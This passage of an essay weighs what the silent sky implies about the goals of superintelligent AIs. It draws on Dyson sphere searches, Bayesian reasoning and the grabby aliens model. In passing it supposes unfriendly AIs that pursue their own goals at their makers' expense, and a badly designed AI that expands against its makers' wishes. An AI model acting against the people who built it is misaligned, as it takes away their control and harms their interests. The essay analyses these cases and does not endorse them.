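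One commenter replied that we don't see large AI civilizations either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is a separate question. The answer was that a single dominant AI is much more likely than a biological population to have consistent long-term preferences and enforce them. This helps explain why one civilization would stay quiet. But if 50 civilizations each produce a dominant AI, all 50 AIs have to agree, and the chance of that is again 0.5 per cent.

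Coercion answers the uniformity objection only if one AI can dominate the others. That AI wouldn't have to stop every attempt to expand. If each of the 50 has a 10 per cent chance of trying, and the enforcer stops nine attempts in ten, the chance that none succeeds rises from 0.5 per cent to 61 per cent. If it stops 99 in 100, the chance is 95 per cent.

The enforcer would have to be close by. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, machines take Mercury apart in 31 years. An enforcer 100 light years away would learn that the work had begun only after it had finished, and would need another thousand years to arrive at a tenth of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes would therefore have to sit in or near every system where a superintelligence might appear. Their estimates suggest that this would take very little energy, but the enforcer would already need to have spread to all those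 systems, which an AI that stayed at home would not have done.

Enforcement reduces the number of AIs that have to choose restraint from 50 to one. That AI would have no rivals to fear, so only its own restraint would keep it from taking the stars. If it has a 90 per cent chance of holding back and its policing works, the galaxy has roughly a 90 per cent chance of staying unconverted. But it would also have to end the independence of any world that tried to expand, and it would have very little time to decide whether to act against a world that was building its own superintelligence.

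Enforcement between galaxies would be slow, because an enforcer here would learn of a conversion in Andromeda at least 2.5 million years late. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) also mentions the finite speed of light as a difficulty for any coordinated effort to avoid contact.

### How long a motive lasts

The argument that aliens should have filled the galaxy also assumes that they never change their minds. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, drops this assumption. He lets E be the number of expanding civilizations and S the number of stagnant ones, counting each colony separately, and writes

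dE/dt = (g − eE − cE)E + cS S + bE

dS/dt = cE E − (eS + cS)S + bS.

In Gros's model, expanding civilizations found colonies but can lose interest in expanding, and stagnant ones can resume. New civilizations of both kinds appear and existing ones die out, with separate rates for each kind. If expanding civilizations lose interest quickly enough, their numbers level off instead of growing exponentially, and the galaxy could contain many of them without being full. Gros doesn't estimate the rates. His evidence that motives fade is that human societies, including colonies, have changed considerably within a few thousand years.

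The model works much less well for AIs that never die. If both extinction rates are zero, the terms for changes of mind cancel when the two equations are added, so the total number of AIs grows by gE plus any births and can never fall. Suppose an expanding AI founds a colony every 100,000 years on average but loses interest after an average of 50,000. It founds only half a colony on average before stopping, and if stagnant AIs never resumed, expansion would soon end. But if they resume after an average of ten million years, the total grows by a factor of e about every ten million years, and one AI becomes 100 billion in about 260 million years. To keep the galaxy from filling, stagnant AIs would have to die or lose interest permanently.

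An AI's motive to refrain could also fade, and a lapse of a century might be long enough for it to take apart a living planet. For 50 AIs to have an even chance of all refraining for a billion years, each could lapse no more than about once every 72 billion years on average. A single enforcer could lapse about once every 1.4 billion years on average and have the same chance, unless its copies in different systems can lapse separately.

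Human societies are a poor guide to whether an AI could be that steady. Bostrom lists keeping final goals unchanged as an instrumental goal, and software can check itself against a stored copy, which a culture can't. If this makes a desire to spare living worlds last, it should also make a desire to convert them last. A restrained AI could also have its probes watch each other, so that if one copy's goals drifted, its neighbours could stop it before it converted much. A patient converter could use the same method to deal with any copy that began to prefer leaving a world alone.

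## What searches for large-scale engineering have found

An AI that enclosed a star would hide the star's visible light but would still have to get rid of heat, because using energy doesn't destroy it. A computer that draws 100 watts releases 100 watts of heat into the room, and a swarm of solar collectors that captured all the Sun's light would eventually have to radiate the same amount of power as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that astronomers look for this waste heat in the infrared, and such structures are now called Dyson spheres after him.

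### Temperature and wavelength

A swarm of radius R that radiates a star's whole output L from its outer surface settles at the temperature T for which

L = 4πR²σT⁴,

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. A larger swarm is therefore cooler, and a cooler one glows at longer wavelengths. Its brightest wavelength in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) is about 2,900 divided by its temperature in kelvins.

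| Temperature | Radius around the Sun (Earth's distance = 1) | Brightest wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| 600 K | 0.4 | 5 micrometres |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 10 micrometres |
| 100 K | 16 | 29 micrometres |
| 50 K | 62 | 58 micrometres |
| 30 K | 170 | 97 micrometres |

The Sun is brightest at about 0.5 micrometres and emits little at the longer infrared wavelengths where a swarm would radiate, so even a partial swarm would stand out. If a 300 K swarm captured a tenth of a Sun-like star's light, the star would look 10 per cent dimmer, but the system would be about 60 times as bright at 12 micrometres. Warm dust can have the same effect, so extra infrared light doesn't prove that a swarm exists.

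An AI could escape notice by keeping its structures cold. Most recent searches rely on the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a NASA space telescope that mapped the sky in 2010 at four wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres. At 22 micrometres, a swarm completely enclosing a Sun-like star would be about 45 times as bright as the star if the swarm were at 50 K, but only a twentieth as bright at 30 K. A colder swarm has to be larger, so its material is spread more thinly. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere large enough to stay at 50 K, would make an iron sheet less than a hundred atoms thick. But erasing bits takes less energy at lower temperatures, so an AI that wanted computation would have a reason to find more material and build at temperatures that WISE detects poorly.

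Storing the star's energy would also reduce the heat, but storing one year of the Sun's output as hydrogen and oxygen fuel would take more than a hundred times the Earth's mass. Antimatter is far more compact, and a billion years of output would need only about 22 Earth masses of matter and antimatter. However, every known way of making antimatter turns nearly all the energy into heat. The star would still go dark, which astronomers might notice.

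### Whole galaxies

In a 2015 paper led by Roger Griffith, Wright and colleagues searched WISE data for galaxies full of Dyson spheres. They estimated the largest share of each galaxy's starlight that aliens could be turning into waste heat at 100 to 600 K. The estimates were upper limits because the model included only old stars and alien waste heat, so it counted the heat from natural warm dust as alien. They started with 202,851 objects that looked larger than a point at 12 micrometres, discarded artefacts and obvious stars, inspected 75,846 by eye, and studied the 563 reddest more closely.

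About 100,000 galaxies appeared large enough in the sky for this method. None could be turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty could be turning more than half, but they are presumably dusty galaxies that are forming stars quickly. Given no cases among 100,000, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 33,000 such galaxies exceeds 85 per cent. Michael Garrett then compared the infrared and radio brightness of the least understood galaxies. Star formation increases both, whereas waste heat should increase only the infrared. Most of the galaxies fitted the pattern expected from star formation.

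These limits apply to starlight, most of which comes from a minority of stars. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, roughly estimates that stars brighter than the Sun supply 97 per cent of the light, yet about nine in ten stars are fainter than the Sun. An AI could enclose all the fainter stars and capture only about 3 per cent of its galaxy's light, far too little for this search to detect. A patient AI might prefer these stars, because the smallest of them burn for trillions of years.

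Lacki himself looked for something much colder. He points out that a shell around the Sun, kept at a comfortable temperature and as heavy per square metre as an ordinary building wall, would need 60 times the Earth's mass. Red giants, which supply much of a galaxy's light, are typically several hundred times brighter than the Sun and would need shells several hundred times heavier. An AI doesn't need floors or walls, so it could instead fill its galaxy with artificial dust made of tiny antennas. With enough dust, the whole galaxy would become opaque and glow at no more than about a degree above the 2.7 K background radiation.

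A galaxy like that would be invisible to WISE but bright in microwaves, which the Planck satellite had already mapped. At low frequencies, its brightness would rise roughly as the square of the frequency. Lacki checked Planck's list of sources at 100 gigahertz and found none with this spectrum. This rules out shrouded galaxies the size of the Milky Way within about 2.3 billion light years, a region with some three million galaxies. He concludes that galaxy-wide societies are so rare that they "basically do not exist" in the observable universe.

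That goes further than the evidence. Planck could detect a galaxy behind a single cold screen, and WISE could detect warm swarms around individual stars, but neither covers swarms at 20 to 50 K. Lacki thinks far-infrared surveys can reach down to about 20 K. However, natural dust is typically at that temperature too, and it already absorbs about half of a normal galaxy's visible and ultraviolet light.

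Looking for missing starlight avoids the problem of temperature. In 1999 James Annis compared the brightness of 163 galaxies with the speeds of the stars and gas inside them, which depend on the galaxy's mass. A galaxy whose stars were mostly enclosed would look too faint for its mass. He found none that could have had more than 75 per cent of its starlight blocked. Wright and colleagues also checked 1,732 hydrogen sources from radio surveys for galaxies with enclosed stars, and found no bright infrared source without visible starlight.

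We also see distant galaxies as they were in the past. The furthest of Lacki's three million galaxies appear as they were about two billion years ago, so we could not yet see anything an AI has built there since.

### Stars near the Sun

Searches of nearby stars can look for individual Dyson spheres. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) started with five million stars within about 1,000 light years. It kept some 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, and compared them with 220,745 models of stars with partial Dyson swarms, which were at 100 to 700 K and captured at least a tenth of the star's light. About 11,000 stars matched a model to within roughly 20 per cent in brightness. A neural network then removed stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks, including inspection by eye, left seven candidates. All seven were red dwarfs, which are small,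 cool stars that rarely have enough warm dust to explain the infrared light detected.

WISE can't separate objects closer together than about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres or 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A dusty galaxy far behind a star can therefore look like heat from the star itself. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) reports much sharper radio images taken near one candidate. They show that the radio source is a galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

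The project later added three candidates, H, I and J. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) used existing images to check the other nine. They tested whether the infrared light was centred on each star and looked for faint neighbours. Candidates D and I showed no obvious sign of a background galaxy.

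For a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. A real swarm would lie so close to its star that the two would appear as a single point even in Webb's images. Instead, the images showed a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star, and the galaxies' spectra showed that they were billions of light years away. At 15 micrometres, the star supplied only about 2 per cent of the light at D and 10 per cent at E.

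| Candidate | Evidence for a background source, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra show a galaxy |
| G | Sharp radio images show an active galaxy |
| B, C | Strong evidence from existing images |
| A | Suggestive, with a nearby radio source |
| F, H, J | Marginal |
| I | None so far |

Since D had also looked clean in the older images, the lack of evidence against candidate I is not very impressive.

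Suazo and colleagues underestimated the number of false matches with background galaxies because of a selection effect. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at about 12 in a million, and applied this only to stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two to four false matches. But WISE might have detected some of those stars only because a background galaxy made them look bright enough. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 false matches. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, because other checks would have rejected many of these pairs.

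They suspect that all seven original candidates could be cases of this kind, mostly involving rare galaxies in which a black hole heats thick dust. Known galaxies of this type are about 16 times too rare to explain all seven, but existing counts cover brighter ones, and fainter ones should be more common. The explanation is therefore plausible for the remaining candidates, though astronomers have not confirmed it for each one.

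Even if none of the candidates is real, the galaxy could still contain many Dyson spheres. If an AI had enclosed 100,000 stars at random, about five would be expected among the five million searched, and a perfect search would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none. But this search could have discarded a real swarm that was too cold, captured too little light or sat in a nebula, and an AI need not choose stars at random. In 2022 the same project used a simpler method on more than 100 million stars and put the limit, in the most favourable case, at about one star in 100,000, which still allows about a million Dyson spheres in the Milky Way.

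### Probes in the Solar System

An AI that only wanted to watch the Earth could use a probe that gave off almost no heat. Around 1980 Robert Freitas looked for probes at Lagrange points, where the combined gravity of two bodies lets an object stay in place with little or no fuel. Centauri Dreams reports that his searches found none. It also reports that, more recently, AI models have identified debris from human missions in images of the Moon from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, and that they might be able to find an alien probe too.

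The orbiter's sharpest images have pixels about half a metre wide, so a probe one metre across would cover about four of them. At that resolution, an image of the whole Moon would have 150 trillion pixels, too many for people to inspect by eye. Software would have to do the search and distinguish an unfamiliar machine from an odd rock, and dust might cover a probe that landed long ago.

Elsewhere the search has hardly begun. A probe one metre wide in the asteroid belt that reflected a tenth of the sunlight hitting it would be about a hundred times too faint for the deepest telescope images ever taken, and it would move during the exposure. Even a complete search of everything inside the Moon's orbit would cover less than a trillionth of the volume inside Neptune's. Comparing volumes may exaggerate the problem, since a probe sent to study the Earth would probably stay fairly close, but nobody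 has searched even nearby space thoroughly for something that small.

### What Lane and Smart predicted

Lane predicts that we will find hidden probes on or near the Earth, but no deliberate beacon or widespread colonization. Radio astronomers have found no beacon, but they have searched only a tiny share of the possible signals. In 2018 Jason Wright and two colleagues compared the share searched so far to a small swimming pool's share of the oceans. Even a beacon might not refute Lane, because he allows that young civilizations may send signals. He expects us to miss them because a civilization soon becomes a threat to whoever is watching it.

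His prediction about colonization has faced a better test. If the nearest few million stars had been full of warm Dyson spheres, Project Hephaistos should have found many of them, and Lane would have been wrong about at least one civilization. The infrared searches therefore count against widespread conversion, but they don't favour Lane's hidden observers over an empty galaxy, because both would produce the same result.

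Lane proposes a test for hidden probes using reports of unidentified objects in the sky. Investigators would rank the reports by how hard they are to explain as hoaxes, mistakes or known objects. They would then check whether the highest-ranked reports fit the behaviour he expects of a probe, such as monitoring advanced weapons, avoiding cities and not returning to the same visible place. He says a better-than-chance match would tend to confirm his hypothesis, and no positive correlation would tend to falsify it.

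The test is weaker than it sounds, because armed forces fly secret aircraft near weapons sites and away from cities. Those places also have radar and trained observers, so reports from them would tend to rank highly even if no aliens were involved. A probe that hid well would produce no reports. The conclusion also depends heavily on what an investigator already believes. In Lane's own example, an anomalous report has a 50 per cent chance of arising if aliens are here and a 5 per cent chance of arising by hoax or mistake if they aren't. Such a report should raise an investigator's confidence that aliens are here from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, or from 10 per cent to 53 per cent.

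In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart predicts that each civilization's radio, television and radar leakage will reliably cease as it matures and withdraws, and that visible signs of its planets and their atmospheres will disappear later. To test this, astronomers would have to find a leaking civilization and watch it go quiet, but they haven't found one. An old civilization that was still leaking would be good evidence against Smart's prediction, but he also says that a few civilizations may fail to withdraw, so he could treat a single case as one of these exceptions.

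Smart also predicts that planets with signs of life will be much scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the oldest civilizations should already have withdrawn. This prediction is clearer, but nobody can test it yet. Astronomers have not confirmed life on any planet beyond the Earth, and most of the planetary atmospheres they can study are within a few thousand light years, while the centre of the galaxy is about 26,000 light years away. If 10 per cent of planets in our region and 5 per cent in the inner ring had signs of life, a survey would need about 430 planets in each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even if it found less life in the inner ring, the cause might be exploding stars, which are more common towards the centre. Finding just as much life there would be easier to interpret, because it would contradict Smart's prediction.

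### Can anyone test restraint?

Whether restraint can be tested depends on what the AI does. Critics say it can't be, since an AI that leaves everything alone looks the same as no AI. But an AI that spared living worlds and enclosed the bright stars everywhere else would have been conspicuous, and astronomers have found no such galaxy among the 100,000 in the WISE search. An AI that enclosed only faint stars, or kept its swarms very cold, could have escaped the searches so far, but better telescopes might find it. Some telescopes proposed for the 2030s would separate infrared sources more sharply than WISE, and one would also observe at wavelengths of up to 45 micrometres, where cooler swarms are brighter.

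A failed search for hidden probes is evidence against them only to the extent that it could have found them. If a search has a chance q of finding a probe that is there, finding nothing multiplies the odds of its presence by 1 − q. A search with a 90 per cent chance of success would cut the odds tenfold, but one with a chance of one in a million would barely change them. If an AI could hide its probes perfectly, q would be zero and no search could provide evidence against them. Lane, however, expects alien technology to malfunction occasionally, so a long and careful watch near the Earth should eventually detect a malfunction. But he doesn't say how often malfunctions would happen, so he could explain any number of years without detecting one.

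## What the untouched sky says about the goals of AIs

If superintelligences were common and wanted everything they could reach, one of them should have converted the Solar System to its own use long ago. Some people conclude from the Solar System's survival that superintelligences don't want everything. This would be welcome evidence, because it wouldn't depend on guesses about how such minds work.

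### The argument from silence

*The Fermi paradox as evidence against the likelyhood of unfriendly AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an unfriendly AI, meaning one that pursues its own goals at its makers' expense, would spread more easily than a friendly one, which would have to follow rules such as sparing inhabited planets. At 1 per cent of light speed, an unfriendly AI's probes would fill the galaxy within millions of years, and the Solar System would already be part of its hardware. Since it isn't, the post concludes that either intelligence is so rare that nobody else in the galaxy has built an AI, or others have built AIs and none of them was unfriendly.

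*Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior*, a post written with help from ChatGPT, goes further. Humans took only about a century to get from primitive computers to the idea of AI, so the post considers it implausible that nobody else built a superintelligence in 13.8 billion years. Since we see no galaxy-scale expansion, it concludes that expansion is a losing strategy. It suggests that expanding AIs may destroy themselves, decide that the risk of conflict is too high, run into older and stronger AIs, or live in a simulation whose operators would end it. The post proposes building this conclusion into AIs as a kind of survival instinct, so that they cooperate with humans out of caution.

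The century is misleading because the Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce anyone who could build a computer, and the speed of the last step doesn't show how often planets complete the earlier ones. The argument must therefore allow for the possibility that there were never any AIs to hold back.

### A test with Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

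Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligences arose within reach of the Solar System. Suppose also, independently, that there is a 20 per cent chance that AIs as a kind hold back. If no AIs arose, or if they hold back, the sky is certain to look untouched. If they arose and don't hold back, it has a 1 per cent chance of looking untouched, perhaps because they set out too recently to have arrived. All these numbers are assumptions. The overall chance of an untouched sky is then

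0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.604.

If AIs hold back, the sky would be untouched whether or not any arose, so the probability of restraint rises from 20 per cent to 0.2 / 0.604, or about 33 per cent. AIs that convert everything are still twice as likely as AIs that hold back. If the chance that AIs arose is only 5 per cent, the probability of restraint rises to just 21 per cent.

The increase is small because we would see the same sky if there were no AIs. In the 50 per cent case, most of the change is a fall in the probability that AIs arose at all, to 17 per cent. AIs that never existed could have had any goals, so their absence isn't evidence about what AIs want.

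| Chance that AIs arose, before looking | Belief in restraint, after looking | Chance that AIs arose, after looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 95% |
| 100% | 96% | 100% |

*Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* effectively starts near the bottom of the table. Before considering any evidence from the sky, Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, which would put us close to the 50 per cent row.

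Making the 1 per cent figure smaller would barely help the argument. If a is the chance that AIs arose, the untouched sky can multiply the odds of restraint by at most 1/(1 − a), even if converting AIs would certainly have been visible. If a is one half, the odds can at most double.

Studying biology may be the best way to strengthen the case for restraint. Suppose astronomers found that life had started independently on several nearby planets, and biologists found good reasons to think intelligence usually follows. If this raised the chance that AIs arose to 90 per cent, the probability we should give to restraint would rise to 70 per cent, although nobody would have learned anything new about AIs.

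Even that wouldn't show why they held back. Suppose a quarter of the original 20 per cent is assigned to the idea that AIs spare living worlds for their knowledge or their histories, and the rest to other motives, such as contentment or fear of rivals. If each motive would lead AIs to leave the whole sky alone, the untouched sky supports them all equally, and the probability of the idea about living worlds rises from 5 per cent to 8 per cent. A physical barrier to interstellar travel would also leave the sky untouched. If we give such a barrier a 20 per cent chance, and subtract that from the share assigned to converting AIs, the probability of restraint rises only to 28 per cent.

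The example also assumes that either all AIs hold back or none do. If they decide separately, a single exception may be enough to change the sky visibly, so an untouched sky is evidence only for restraint that is nearly universal.

### Friendly AIs and accidents

Most replies to the LessWrong post objected that friendly AIs would expand too. They might want room for more happy lives, or want to reach other systems before an unfriendly AI did. Since most systems probably have no life, a rule about sparing inhabited planets would hardly slow them down. One commenter argued that expanding at 0.99999 rather than 0.999999 of light speed would make no difference to what we see. Another added that even a friendly AI limited to a hundredth of light speed could cross the galaxy in about 12 million years. Two weeks later the author accepted the objection. In the Bayesian example, the chance of an untouched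 sky is 1 per cent whether the expanders are friendly or unfriendly, so observing one doesn't change the relative odds of the two.

A weaker version of the argument may still hold. Another commenter suggested that evolution is more likely than chance to produce values such as respect for others' territory, and a friendly AI would take on its makers' values. Suppose civilizations are equally likely to produce friendly or unfriendly AIs, and that there is a 30 per cent chance that all friendly AIs would hold back but only a 10 per cent chance that all unfriendly ones would. If we keep the 50 per cent chance that AIs arose, an untouched sky raises the probability that civilizations produce friendly ones from 50 to 54 per cent, which is too small a rise to be reassuring.

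Peaceful civilizations could also start an expansion by mistake. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) points out that even if advanced species had no ambition, a badly designed AI could expand against its makers' wishes. It suggests that such accidents could be among the largest visible phenomena in the universe. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) adds that harmless scouts might produce destructive descendants as copying errors built up. If AIs are common, an untouched sky therefore requires good engineering as well as restraint.

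### More galaxies

Kipping's argument about waves of technology spreading between galaxies enlarges the region that must have stayed quiet, which can make the untouched sky much better evidence of restraint. Someone might believe that AIs arise in one galaxy in a million and that the chance they show restraint is 20 per cent. AIs are then so unlikely to have arisen in the Milky Way that, if only our galaxy is considered, the untouched sky leaves that belief in restraint at 20 per cent. But Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half of light speed could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. If one galaxy in a million had produced AIs by then, the chance of at least one within range is 1 − e^(−2.6), or 93 per cent, and belief in restraint rises to 75 per cent.

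Searching the larger region helps much less if we don't know how rare AIs are. Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 48 per cent chance that another civilization exists in the galaxy and a 62 per cent chance that one exists in the observable universe. If we generously assume that every such civilization built an AI that could have reached us, extending the search from the galaxy to the observable universe raises belief in restraint from 32 to 39 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is about whether life starts easily or almost never, and if it almost never starts, searching more galaxies makes little difference.

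In Kipping's model, the share of galaxies that the waves have filled is f = 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is the launch rate and k depends on the waves' speed and how long they have travelled. If a given launch rate would fill half of all galaxies, a rate ten times higher would fill 99.9 per cent. A half-filled universe therefore requires a launch rate in a fairly narrow range.

Kipping calculates that our existence requires a launch rate of around 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years, and compares this with the cosmological constant, which is far smaller than quantum theory suggests. The comparison seems weak. The launch rate isn't a fundamental constant, as he acknowledges, and no theory predicts a much larger natural value for it. Any lower rate, including zero, would also be compatible with our existence. If a launch requires life, intelligence, a working AI and a decision to expand, a very small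 rate needn't be surprising.

### Only unconverted places have observers

The calculations so far assume that we could have found ourselves under a converted sky, which is false if conversion prevents new civilizations from appearing. The evidence would then be subject to a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. Even if AIs had converted 99 of every 100 galaxies, a young civilization in one of the remaining galaxies would find its neighbourhood untouched, as we do.

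The 1 per cent in the example was the chance that a given place would escape conversion. Accounting for the selection effect means replacing it with the chance that a young civilization sees an untouched sky, given that it exists. For its own neighbourhood that chance is 100 per cent whatever AIs want, so belief in restraint stays at 20 per cent.

This is also a serious problem for the survival instinct that *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* recommends. A new AI would see silence even in a universe where expansion almost always succeeds, because its makers could only have evolved somewhere the expansion hadn't reached. It would therefore have no reason to treat the silence as evidence that other AIs failed, and a superintelligence would presumably notice this.

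The distant sky can still provide evidence, because a civilization could see a conversion that hadn't reached it yet. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late* why it might have little time to do so. Suppose an AI starts to expand a billion light years away. If we ignore the expansion of space, we could first see it a billion years later. Its machines would arrive another billion years after that if they travelled at half of light speed, but only about 10 million years after the light if they travelled at 99 per cent of light speed.

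A formula gives the chance of seeing nothing. Let s be the speed of the waves as a fraction of light speed, and f the share of galaxies they have filled. A galaxy is still unconverted if no wave started near enough to have reached it. It also sees no conversion if no wave started near enough for its light to have arrived, and the volume in question is 1/s³ times as large. If waves start at random, the chance that a civilization in an unconverted galaxy sees nothing is

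(1 − f)^(1/s³ − 1).

The expansion of space doesn't change this, because it reduces the reach of light and the waves in the same proportion. Now suppose that converting AIs, if they arose, would have filled half the universe by today. Replacing the 1 per cent with the formula's result gives the following.

| Speed of expansion (fraction of light speed) | Chance of seeing nothing | Belief in restraint, starting from 20% |
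|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically zero | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 20% |

An untouched sky is therefore good evidence against slow conversion but almost none against fast conversion. In Kipping's slow case, where waves at a tenth of light speed have filled half of all galaxies, light from hundreds of launches should have reached each remaining galaxy. We would have at least an even chance of seeing nothing only if waves at that speed had filled no more than about 0.07 per cent of the universe. All this assumes that a converted galaxy looks different and that astronomers would have noticed the difference at great distances. The second assumption is generous, given how few galaxies they have checked closely.

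Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, calls the same possibility an "extragalactic Fermi paradox". We might see no civilizations beyond the Milky Way even if others have already filled a substantial part of the universe. He also proposes a limit on what observers should expect to see that depends only on how fast civilizations expand.

### The grabby aliens model

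*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that expanding civilizations have probably filled a large part of the universe. In its model, grabby civilizations all expand in every direction at the same speed and visibly change the space they control. Each stops expanding when it meets another, and no civilization like ours can start inside its territory. A galaxy-converting AI fits this description well. The model rules out the zoo hypothesis by assumption, so it can't show that no civilization is watching us from inside its own territory.

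Hanson and colleagues start from how early humanity has appeared. They use Carter's rule that the chance of producing intelligence grows as the nth power of the time available, where n is the number of very unlikely, or "hard", steps required. About 95 per cent of stars will last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 100 times as long as another has 100⁶, or a trillion, times the chance of producing a civilization. Most civilizations should then appear in the very distant future, around small stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1 per cent of civilizations should have appeared by now.

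Grabby civilizations would explain why we are so early. If they will fill the universe long before the small stars burn out, any civilization still surrounded by empty space must have appeared near the beginning.

The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we can observe.

They estimate the number of hard steps from the Earth's history. If a planet completes several hard steps before it stops being habitable, the steps should each take about the same time on average, even if some are much harder than others. The time left over at the end should be about as long as one step. The Earth will be suitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion more years, out of a total of roughly 5.4 billion. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives 4.9 intervals, or 3.9 steps plus the time left over. Life may have appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable,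 which implies 12.5 steps by the same method. They use six as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible, after allowing for the difference between one planet and a whole galaxy.

Hanson and colleagues use today's date to estimate how often grabby civilizations appear. In their model, the chance that one has started in a given region by time t is proportional to (t/k)ⁿ, where k sets how common they are. Humanity might start one within ten million years, which is short on a cosmic timescale, so they treat today's date as a random draw from the dates when grabby civilizations begin. They think the date is informative even if our descendants never expand.

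The estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand comes from the fact that we see no sign of them. When a grabby civilization begins, others already fill a third to a half of the universe on average. If they expanded slowly, we should see regions much larger than the full Moon that look different from the rest of the sky. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit the observations very badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that these civilizations expand at more than half of light speed.

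Under these estimates, grabby civilizations control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe today. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The middle half of the estimates for that meeting runs from about 500 million to 2.2 billion years with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, and from 200 to 900 million years with twelve steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light.

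### How many quiet civilizations?

In the model, restrained AIs belong to the other group, quiet civilizations, along with civilizations that die out or never leave home. Hanson and colleagues estimate how many quiet civilizations there must be for each grabby one before we should expect a quiet one near us. The approximate figures below assume six hard steps and expansion close to light speed.

| Where we expect one quiet civilization | Quiet civilizations needed for each grabby one |
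|---|---|
| Active anywhere in the universe, with its light reaching us now | over 1,000 |
| In our galaxy at any time before now | over 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now, if each lasts a million years | over 10 million |

The last figure is higher than necessary for an AI that never dies, because the required ratio falls as quiet civilizations last longer, until it reaches the 10,000 for our galaxy's whole past. Even then, for a restrained AI to be likely to be watching the Earth from somewhere in the Milky Way, all but about one civilization in 10,000 would have to hold back, fail or die. If there were only ten quiet civilizations for each grabby one, the expected number of earlier civilizations in our galaxy would be about 0.001. When one of the paper's authors asked people on Twitter about humanity's prospects, the median answer implied a 40 per cent chance of becoming grabby. If that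 is typical of civilizations, we should expect no neighbours in this galaxy.

This doesn't show that restraint is rare. The model's estimate of the number of quiet civilizations is a multiple of its estimate for grabby ones, which assumes that our date is typical of theirs. If every AI held back, there would be no grabby civilizations and no deadline, so the calculation would not apply. We would then need another explanation for our early date, if it needs one.

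The date of our appearance may not need an explanation. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues challenged the hard-steps idea in 2025, arguing that major evolutionary changes may have had to wait for the right conditions, such as enough oxygen, and then happened fairly easily. The planets of small stars may also be poor places for life, because flares can strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that ocean worlds would avoid most such problems, and that we would have to exclude small stars almost completely to make our date look ordinary. If either objection is right, we lose the model's main reason for believing in grabby civilizations, but the selection effect still applies to any that exist.

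Two kinds of observation could help. Moore (2022), reviewing the paper for Centauri Dreams, suggests that if we are early, many planets should have life that has completed only some of the steps. Searches for living planets may therefore be more likely to succeed than searches for civilizations. Hanson and colleagues also consider that grabby civilizations might change their galaxies only slightly. In that case, the empty-looking sky would not limit estimates of their speed, and astronomers might find faint circular borders across large parts of the sky.

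### Why aren't we the aliens?

*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta, 2023) uses the selection effect to argue against the grabby aliens model. If grabby civilizations fill the universe, nearly everyone who ever lives will live in one of them. Suppose they will contain a trillion observers for every one in a young civilization. An observer chosen at random would then have a one-in-a-trillion chance of being in our position, on a single planet before the expansion. If nobody ever expanded, our position would be normal, so finding ourselves in it looks like very strong evidence against grabby aliens. Aaronson raises the same problem and says that Hanson simply takes it as given that our experience is a human one.

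One reply is that an AI could convert a galaxy without having any experiences, and so add no observers. Nobody knows whether it could. Another is to limit our reference class, the observers we compare ourselves with, to those in civilizations that are still young. Hanson's argument about our early date needs roughly this reference class. But it seems arbitrary to include civilizations that might start a trillion years from now and exclude the descendants of those that already exist.

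Barta's argument doesn't particularly favour restraint either. An AI that kept to a few stars could still run far more minds than have ever lived on Earth. If those minds count, our position is evidence against restrained AIs as well as converting ones, and the most likely explanation is that no AIs arose. In the Bayesian example, belief in restraint then returns to 20 per cent, and it is only a belief about what AIs would do if any existed.

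### Two ways to count ourselves

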